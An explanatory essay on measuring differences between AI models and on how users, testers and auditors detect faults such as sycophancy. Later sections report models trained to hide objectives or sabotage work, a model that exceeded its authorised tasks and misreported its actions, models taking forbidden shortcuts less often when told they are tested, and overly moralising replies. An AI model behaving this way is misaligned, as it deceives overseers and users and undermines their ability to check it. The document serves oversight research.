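All these figures assume independent answers, but panelists usually give several each. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are better judges than others. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the testers should multiply the number of answers they need by the design effect:

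design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that half the panel guesses and the other half is right 70% of the time. The average is then 60%, and ρ is about 0.04. If 20 people give 20 answers each, the design effect is 1.8, so their 400 answers are equivalent to about 220 independent ones. If 100 people give four answers each, the equivalent is about 360. However many answers the 20 people give, they can never be equivalent to more than about 480 independent ones, because the testers are still generalising from only 20 people.

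Research on human ratings of AI text supports using more people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with the same number of judgments but different numbers of judges, and statistical power dropped sharply with few judges. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

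Repeated answers from the same person are less of a problem when the aim is only to learn whether a difference is perceptible. In a debate among audio enthusiasts, a contributor to Stereophile's *An Amplifier Listening Test A Comment on the Statistics* argued that one listener who is right ten times out of ten has provided ten pieces of evidence, not one. That is correct if the testers shuffle the samples before every trial. Someone who can't hear a difference then has an even chance of being right each time, so ten answers from one person are as independent as ten answers from ten people. A perfect score is strong evidence that this listener hears a difference, but it doesn't show that anyone else does.

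For the same reason, replays don't undermine the finding that the festival's players could identify the deceptive copy slightly better than chance. Candussio and colleagues' game reassigned the roles for each game, so a player's guesses in different games were still independent. Replays affect only the estimate of how well visitors in general would do.

Claims of equivalence are much more vulnerable. Christensen warns that the standard test may make it too easy to conclude similarity when people differ in ability. Suppose that one user in five picks the more sycophantic model 80% of the time and everybody else guesses. The average is 56%, which is above the 55% margin, so the models are not equivalent. If 620 people answer once each, the chance of wrongly concluding that they are equivalent is less than 2%. If ten people answer 62 times each, the chance is about 16%, mainly because a group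 of ten will often include at most one person who can tell the models apart.

### Too few prompts

Questions cause the same difficulty as people. Two models may differ greatly on one question and not at all on the next, so we can learn little about other questions from a hundred judgments about the same one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions.

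Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller, who works at Anthropic, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the margin of error about three times as large, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Ten prompts about vaccine myths would probably overlap in a similar way.

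Collecting more replies to the same prompts helps up to a point. In Miller's example, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect between two models is about 13 percentage points if each model answers every question once. Ten answers per question lower this to under 8 points, but even unlimited answers would only lower it to 6.6, because the questions would still be a random sample. Miller also advises giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

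When testers have both repeated judges and repeated prompts, they can add a term for each:

design effect = 1 + (answers per judge − 1)ρ_judge + (answers per prompt − 1)ρ_prompt

Suppose 40 judges make ten comparisons each, with a ρ of 0.04 for judges and 0.1 for prompts. If the testers use only 20 prompts, each prompt gets 20 answers, the design effect is about 3.3, and the 400 answers are worth about 120 independent ones. With 200 prompts, they are worth about 270. New prompts cost much less than new judges, so testers have little reason to use only a few.

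Researchers who evaluate AI text have often used too little data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a leading conference, with three raters and 100 texts, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) says that better models differ less often and more subtly, so comparing them takes more judgments. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems, 100 to 200 raters were enough for a stable ranking, but small gaps between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

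### Planning a panel

The table below summarizes the main figures. The last column assumes that each person gives ten answers with a ρ of 0.04, which gives a design effect of about 1.4, and that nearly every answer concerns a new prompt. Testers can replace this ρ with one measured in a pilot study. Where the table gives a very small panel, testers should still recruit at least 20 or 30 people, because three judges can't represent a company's users, even if they can show that a difference is perceptible.

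| Aim | Independent answers | People giving ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a d′ of 1, forced choice | 21 | 3 |
| Detect a d′ of 0.5, forced choice | 79 | 11 |
| Detect a d′ of 0.24, forced choice | 350 | 48 |
| Detect a d′ of 1, triangle test | 198 | 27 |
| Detect a d′ of 0.5, triangle test | about 2,740 | about 370 |
| Show that fewer than 55% choose correctly | 615 | 84 |
| Show that between 45% and 55% choose correctly | about 850 | about 116 |
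| Estimate the share who notice unprompted, to within 10 points | 97 | 97, answering once each |
| Tell a 1% from a 3% rate, 30% of cases noticed, no false alarms | about 2,600 per model | about 350 per model |
| The same, with 5% false alarms | about 33,000 per model | about 4,400 per model |

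## Can software tell models apart where people cannot?

Some of the tests in the previous section would take thousands of people. A program can collect and compare thousands of replies in a few hours, often for a few dollars. Researchers compare replies in three main ways. Statistical tests check whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model, classifiers identify the model that wrote a text, and counterfactual tests send a prompt twice with one feature changed.

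### Are two models the same?

Many companies sell access to models that other companies developed. To save money, they may run a model in a simplified form without telling customers, for example by storing its internal numbers less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way for customers to check. To compare a service, B, with a trusted copy of the model, A, the tester does the following:

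1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from A and from B. Gao and colleagues mostly used scraps of Wikipedia text, which the models had to continue for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Line up two replies to the same prompt and find the share of positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average this share over pairs of replies from A, over pairs from B, and over mixed pairs.
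4. Calculate the distance between the models:

   distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

5. Pool the replies, shuffle the labels "A" and "B" at random, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose that two replies from A match at 40% of positions on average, two replies from B at 44%, and a reply from A and a reply from B at 35%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.35, or 0.14. If A and B were the same model, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the distance would be close to zero. Like the control pairs in a degree-of-difference test, the same-model pairs show how much replies vary when the model stays the same.

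With 250 replies from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text that makes it traceable. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. It also detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the training used code and the test used Wikipedia. No one showed the same replies to human judges, but people would probably have missed many of these changes.

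Gao and colleagues then spent the summer of 2024 testing 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per test, and flagged 11 of them. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was.

### When the difference is harmless

A sensitive test also picks up differences that nobody cares about. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and it answered yes 87% of the time. Adding dots to the initials raised this to 95%. By the previous section's formula for comparing two rates, about 210 replies to each wording are enough to detect this difference. Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing a new question with a set of questions the user considers equivalent, and reporting a difference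 only if its answers don't match those to any question in the set. An equivalence margin serves a similar purpose.

Companies that sell access to a model also make harmless choices that alter its replies, such as how much randomness to allow, how strongly to discourage repetition and what standing instructions to add. These choices cause trouble for both *Model Equality Testing* and one of its successors, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The successor needs only one reply per prompt from the service, so its prompts can look like ordinary traffic. According to *DiFR* (2025), testers typically generate 100 replies to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model. They then rank the service's reply among them by how probable its words are under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

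*API-TAIL* (2026) examined services that secretly answer a tenth of requests with a cheaper model. Once the researchers had set the thresholds high enough to tolerate honest variation, neither of the older tests ever detected the substitution with 200 requests. The paper's own test measures how surprising each reply is under the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that still stand out. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

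In the three settings where the test did worse, the cheaper model was the previous release of the advertised one, and in one of them the test's statistical power was zero. Users also go from one release to the next when a company updates its chatbot. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

Even a real and large difference between models may be only weakly related to quality. When Gao and colleagues compared different services' versions of the Llama models on programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. None of these tests shows which model flatters more or makes more mistakes.

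### Recognising the author

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested it on identifying which chatbot had written new replies. They ran similar tests on models that were harder to tell apart.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing rate |
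|---|---|---|
| Which of five companies' chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| Which of four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Which of the two most similar sizes | 63.1% | 50% |
| Which of five randomness settings of one model | 37.9% | 20% |

*M4GT-Bench* reports that researchers who tried to identify models after reading five examples did no better than chance. The classifier was trained on thousands of times as many examples, so the gap between them is partly due to training.

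The software identified models mostly by their choice of words. Accuracy hardly fell when the words of each reply were shuffled, and it stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the replies. In a test with four smaller models, telling them to avoid formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Software may therefore still identify a model after testers strip out headings and bullet points, even if a human panel cannot.

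Versions of the same model are much harder to tell apart. For the two most similar sizes of Qwen2.5, a classifier was right 63.1% of the time, which is a d′ of about 0.7. A classifier with low accuracy can still detect a difference if it has enough replies. If it is right 52% of the time on single replies, where guessing gives 50%, it needs about 3,900 replies to show with 80% power that two models differ.

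A classifier trained this way learns to detect whatever differs between the models, which may be how often they use certain phrases. Testers can instead train one to tell faulty replies from sound ones, but it may still rely on an incidental habit in the writing, as the classifier for the festival's detective game may have done.

### Changing one feature

Testers can measure a particular fault by sending two prompts that differ in one respect and comparing the replies. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) to test whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. ChatGPT can remember a name from earlier chats, and the researchers report that it had access to one in about 15% of chats. Users can hardly detect this bias themselves, because someone called Ashley never sees the reply that Anthony would have received.

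The researchers generated replies to the opening messages of real chats, varying the name in the chatbot's memory. One message asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. With the name Anthony, 95% of the replies were about engineering, compared with about half with the name Ashley. Replacing "5" with "some" removed the difference, so a tester who tried only that wording would have found no bias.

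A single pair of replies proves little. If both names received each kind of project half the time, a quarter of pairs would still give Ashley education and Anthony engineering. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

This is 25% − 25%, or zero, when both names have even splits. It is about 45% for the actual replies if every such pair counts as a stereotype.

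An AI model judged the pairs of replies and was almost useless at first. When the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group, it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. In signal detection terms, its criterion was far too low. Hiding the groups solved most of the problem, and the model's ratings then closely matched those of human raters for gender, but less closely for race.

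Across random English prompts, the net rate for harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Even someone who could see both versions of every reply would have to compare more than 1,000 pairs, on average, to find one case. The rate exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write stories, but stayed below 1% for the other models on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of the replies. They also looked for patterns, such as simpler language for one group, that become visible only across several thousand chats.

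The study covers only the effect of the name. Real users also differ in what they ask and how they write, and a chatbot could respond to those differences in ways that swapping names won't reveal.

The same approach works for sycophancy if testers change the user's stated belief and keep the rest of the question the same, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. With an answer key, testers need about 170 questions per model to distinguish a model that endorses 10% of false beliefs from one that endorses 21%. Unlike an equality test or a classifier, this method shows which model has the fault and how often it occurs.

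### Different causes, similar replies

Two models can be equally sycophantic for different reasons. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied this with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They gave it 948 situations involving pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading figures. In each situation, the model played several characters. One agreed to preserve harmony, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. For comparison, the model also played a neutral character and one who firmly resisted pressure.

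A language model then read the replies and identified the character correctly 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the approval-seeker in 72% of cases and the harmony-seeker in 49%, but the conflict-avoider in only 19%. A simple classifier trained on Gemma's internal activity separated the sycophantic characters perfectly.

This comparison favours the internal classifier, which had labelled examples to learn from while the language model had none. The researchers also recorded the internal activity just after Gemma read the description of its character, so the classifier may simply have detected which description was in the prompt. When they left out the characters and relied on the situations to create the pressure, accuracy was still 96.7%. But the situations differed in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have detected those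 differences.

The experiment therefore shows that similar replies can occur with different internal states, but not that looking inside a model would reveal sycophancy that is not visible in its text. When a chatbot endorses a user's mistake, the user has little reason to care which kind of sycophancy was responsible. Developers have more reason to care, because a fix for one kind may not work on another.

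### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could find a fault in a model without being told what it was. They trained the model to exploit 52 invented flaws in the scoring system that companies use in training (*Diff Mining*, 2026). One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

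*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model and three discovered its objective. Their methods included questioning the model, examining its internal activity and analysing its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. With only one failure, we can't tell whether the missing data or the team itself was responsible, but ordinary users and most outside testers lack that data too.

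*Split Personality Training* (2026) argues that outsiders can't detect these flaws from the replies alone, because the flaws are fictional. A user might notice chocolate in a stew recipe but would have no reason to connect it with an odd habit in the model's programming.

Later researchers repeated the search with software. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents again needed tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same model, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. *Diff Mining* compares how strongly a model favours each possible next word before and after extra training. On an open copy of the model, this method found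 words, such as "chocolate", connected with at least a third of the 52 flaws.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess to it. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest models to audit, the agent's success rate averaged 22% across all tools.

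The agent reliably found flattery by chatting, because flattery appeared in ordinary replies. But it found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. This kind of sycophancy appears only after the user makes a mistake, which also made it hard for the students in the debugging experiment to find. When the agent could also read summaries of longer test conversations, it succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts.

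These hit rates are generous because the agent could make ten guesses about each model. There is also no false alarm rate, because every model had something to find.

### What people still add

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports on the models. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

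The human classified all five correctly, which tossing a coin for each model would achieve once in 32 attempts. The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores had exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the program combined thousands of notes. If a saboteur scores 10 for misbehaviour instead of 1 in one conversation out of a hundred, its average rises by only 0.09. The human instead read the conversations with the highest scores, and found many of the incriminating ones through a rating for bizarre behaviour, which wasn't specifically about sabotage.

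The saboteurs were easier to detect because they had not been trained to hide what they did. The harmless versions sometimes behaved oddly too, which made them harder to tell apart from the saboteurs. If they had behaved as well as the public version of Claude, the program would have succeeded on its own. The human was an expert who does this work for Anthropic's real audits, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users. A program could also learn to report its most alarming conversations instead of its averages.

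Software can also look for differences that nobody has specified. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model compare two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts, group the differences it found, and check them on new prompts. It found an undocumented increase in tables between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers confirmed that the share of replies containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also caught a model that gave harmful advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons.

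However, it missed a model that the researchers had trained to assume that every user was a woman. The assumption was relevant to few of the 1,000 prompts, and the model never stated it. Millions of users ask about far more things than any test set covers, and a model may behave differently with them than on prompts that look like a test. Some users also devise their own tests, as the Reddit users did to catch sycophancy.

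One user's suspicion is weak evidence, but testers can use it to choose a fault to measure. Anthropic built another agent that takes a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

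## What does choosing models by impression mean for oversight?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

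| Check before release | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good results |
| Hands-on sessions with experts, known as "vibe checks" | How the model feels in use | Some experts felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users | Nothing about sycophancy, which no test before release tracked |
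| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI weighed good scores and satisfied users against a few experts' unease, and it released the update because the users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

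The experts had noticed something that the measurements missed, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI might have measured what made them uneasy if it had shown them both versions' replies to a user who was wrong and asked which version agreed more readily.

OpenAI concluded that it should give such impressions more weight, and said it would block releases because of them even when user trials look good. Whether this is a good rule depends on how often experts feel uneasy about a sound update, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose one update in five has a serious fault and experts feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40% of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 33% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% for updates overall. If they feel uneasy about only 10%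 of the sound ones, that chance is 67%.

The users' approval was misleading, and the trial could hardly have revealed this because both the trial and the training counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whatever else it has learned. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

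### Complaints about Claude

Users of Anthropic's Claude models have also complained that the replies got worse, and Anthropic has twice found they were right. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the first incident, the company reports two bugs and thanks users whose detailed reports helped isolate them. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for a month, and the other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models for ten days. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that an earlier fault in two larger Claude models lasted only 56.5 hours.

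The second incident, in spring 2026, involved Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't tell them from the normal variation in users' feedback, and neither its tests nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the problem. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published about seven weeks later, it blames three separate changes:

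- To make the tool faster, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the models did before answering. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality.
- A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated reviewers had missed it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.
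- A new instruction told the models to keep their messages short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

The changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like one vague decline. Users were right that the tool had got worse, but they couldn't tell from their impressions that there were three causes.

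| Fault | Dates | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first bug | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and others, second bug | 26 August–5 September 2025 | 10 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code, short messages | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 days |

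These durations make complaints look more effective than they are, because the table can include only faults that somebody found. The Claude faults should also have been easy to catch. They made the tool worse at work that programmers care about and can often check, and nobody enjoyed them the way some people enjoy flattery.

More complaints wouldn't necessarily have solved Anthropic's difficulty with normal variation. Suppose a bug affects 1% of replies, and users complain about 35% of the affected replies and 5% of the rest. The bug then raises the complaint rate from 5% to 5.3%. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, a company could detect this rise with about 85,000 replies from before the bug began and 85,000 from after, which a large service produces quickly. But if the rate also drifts by half a percentage point from week to week, because of the news or the kind of work people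 are doing, a rise of 0.3 points will look ordinary however many replies the company counts.

A comparison group that the fault didn't affect would help explain a rise in complaints. Anthropic had one, since the faults in Claude Code didn't affect customers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models. If complaints had risen equally in both groups, the likely explanation would have been the general mood. If they had risen only among Claude Code users, the fault was probably in the tool. The comparison would have been rough because the two groups do different work, but it could have narrowed the search for the cause.

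In July 2026, outside testers diagnosed a complaint much faster. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), users were convinced that Anthropic had made its Fable 5 model "dumber". The testers took a day to show that the model itself hadn't changed and that a safety filter was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8. The users had correctly noticed worse answers but guessed the wrong cause. For the next version, Anthropic published a comparison with and without the stricter safeguards, reporting that they lowered the score on a test of programming tasks by 5.1 points, so customers no longer had to judge the effect from how the model felt.

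### What users do when they notice

Even users who recognise a fault often don't report it. Noshin and colleagues studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that some people who noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy wrote standing instructions telling it to challenge their reasoning. Others learned to ask neutral questions that didn't reveal the answer they hoped for, or skipped the compliments. Some moved to a rival product or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

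The company learns little from most of these responses. A user who skips the compliments looks like any other satisfied customer. A user who writes a good instruction improves their own chatbot, but everyone else still gets the default.

The users also disagreed about whether sycophancy was a fault. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussions were negative about it and 10% were positive. Some people valued the chatbot's affirmation while dealing with trauma or isolation, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Another user abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it came from ChatGPT's flattery. A company that subtracted the negative comments from the positive ones would conclude that people hardly cared, when many had strong and opposing views.

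The percentages are rough because the researchers estimated them by counting words. Their search terms included ordinary words such as "letter" and "press", so some of the discussions may have had little to do with sycophancy. The sample is also biased towards people who notice sycophancy. It comes from a single ChatGPT forum with 11.2 million members, where about 54,000 people wrote the posts and comments. Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public.

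### How people choose a model

Adoption by impression means choosing or keeping a model because it feels good to use, which people often call going by "vibes". In one example from the Reddit study, a user moved to Grok, a rival chatbot, after finding that it reasoned better and that it answered an offensive joke with "that's rude". The joke was a sensible test of whether the chatbot would disagree, but one reply is little evidence of how it would handle a mistake in a tax return.

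OpenAI also relied on impressions when it released the GPT-4o update, even though it had a lot of data. Its user trial measured users' impressions, and combining thousands of them only made that measurement more precise.

Many people don't choose at all. After lowering Claude Code's default level of reasoning, Anthropic displayed notices and added a selector so users could raise it again. Most kept the lower default, even though users had complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic later restored the higher default because users said they preferred it. If most programmers leave a visible setting alone, few people are likely to compare several models to look for a fault that nobody has mentioned.

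Impressions from demanding work such as programming deserve more trust, because programmers can see whether code runs and they lose time when it doesn't. Shortly after Anthropic fixed the last of the Claude Code faults, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

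These examples don't show what share of customers choose by impression. Companies that buy AI can also compare prices, speed and published test scores, which probably matter more than impressions to some of them. But test scores don't reveal faults that the tests don't measure. GPT-4o's sycophantic update generally did well on OpenAI's own tests, so a customer who carefully compared mathematics and coding results could have chosen it too.

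### Can complaints and competition correct a model?

Complaints and lost customers can alert a company to a misbehaving model without relying on any single user's judgment, but users first have to come across the fault, notice it, dislike it and blame the model. They then have to complain or leave, and the company has to work out why. The students in the debugging experiment often noticed only that a chatbot had been less helpful, and they blamed their own prompts.

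Few of the users who meet a fault may end up complaining about it, because some drop out at each step. Suppose a model has a million users and 40% of them meet a fault in a given month. If 30% of those notice it, half of those who notice dislike it, and 1% of those who dislike it complain, the company receives 600 complaints. If the fault is pleasant and only a tenth of those who notice dislike it, the company receives 120. A company that gets 10,000 other complaints a month, with ordinary swings of several hundred, would struggle to detect the extra 600 and would almost certainly miss the extra 120.

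Competition could make a fault worse if users like it. If people prefer a model that flatters them, a company that removes the flattery may lose customers to one that keeps it. The preference experiments suggest a limit to this, since making an ordinary chatbot even more sycophantic brought little or no extra approval. But they also suggest that the ordinary level of sycophancy is already high.

The GPT-4o episode, by contrast, is good evidence that users' impressions can help oversight. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it, so users had no reason to look for a change. The company still knew within three days that something was wrong. A small group of alert users can protect everyone else, because one example that others can reproduce is more useful than thousands of vague complaints. Anthropic says that users who posted such examples made it possible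 to find the Claude Code faults.

But a large group of users can notice a fault that nearly all of them miss individually. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. The fast reaction is therefore consistent with the experiments in which most people didn't notice sycophancy. It gives no reason to expect that a hospital with 20 doctors or a firm with 200 staff would notice a similar change.

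It also helped that the change was sudden, so people could compare the new replies with those they remembered from the week before, and that the flattery was blatant enough for examples to be persuasive. Users might never have reacted so strongly if the model had reached the same level of sycophancy in ten small steps. The complaints also did not remove the sycophancy that people were used to, since the standard GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested later was about as agreeable as their deliberately sycophantic version.

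A crowd of users would have much less evidence of hidden advertising, or of a model that manipulates only a few vulnerable users. Each user sees replies that look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations.

### Article 14 and the duty to remain aware

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign the oversight to people with the necessary skills. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes isn't a deployer, so the Act doesn't require anybody to oversee their conversations about, for example, a divorce or a rash.

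Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that awareness is enough. They also point out that the duty falls on the provider, while much of the bias depends on conditions at the deployer, such as how it organises work and what motivates its staff.

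In signal detection terms, telling overseers to be wary mainly changes their criterion. Suppose a warning turns the reluctant reviewer from the first section into the neutral one, and 20 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty. The reviewer then catches 14 faults instead of 8, but also flags about 304 sound outputs instead of 98. That may be worthwhile in a hospital, but in an office where somebody has to investigate every flag, staff will probably drift back to their old criterion. A warning may also shift the criterion less than this, since the banners about sycophancy that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested hardly changed people's trust.

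The awareness rule is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a court would need to know what the right decision was, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect will often be difficult or impossible to establish. They propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

Such standards could require tests with planted errors, where the tester already knows the right answer. Some overseers would judge cases with the system's advice and others the same cases without it. If 30% of the unaided overseers get a case wrong, and 55% of those shown wrong advice do, the advice has raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. Without the unaided group, an investigator might blame the whole 55% on automation bias, although about 30% would have made the mistake anyway.

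### When tests decide a release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had made the opposite decision about GPT-4o. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said Astra showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of how it reported its actions.

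Users would have found this comparison very hard to make themselves. Someone who delegates a task to a model often relies on its report to learn what it did, so a false report hides the evidence that it is false. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had some tests of deception, but it used them mainly to track progress and rarely to block a release. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat faults in behaviour as a reason not to launch. The Astra decision suggests that the promise had some effect.

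A test can also inform customers without preventing a release. Before launching Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic found that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. Anthropic released the model and published the finding, so customers who needed strict honesty could take into account a problem that pleasant trial conversations would not have revealed.

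Good tests also look for the opposite fault. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that it was much less sycophantic than the previous version but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralising. A test for sycophancy alone would have missed that increase.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a formal test, a problem that users' experience mostly avoids. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

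A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't show how far off the results were. Anthropic's own, narrower figure for the same model counts the test conversations in which the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, puts this share at 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

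Testers can't rely on models to disclose when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor could identify them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The task was designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

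| Model | Took the shortcut, no announcement | Took the shortcut, test announced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

A tester would have found twice as much improvement in the newer model with a task that was obviously a test as with one that was not announced as a test. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one unusual task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour when it assessed Sonnet 5, but even a modest effect matters if testers want to show that two versions differ by less than two percentage points.

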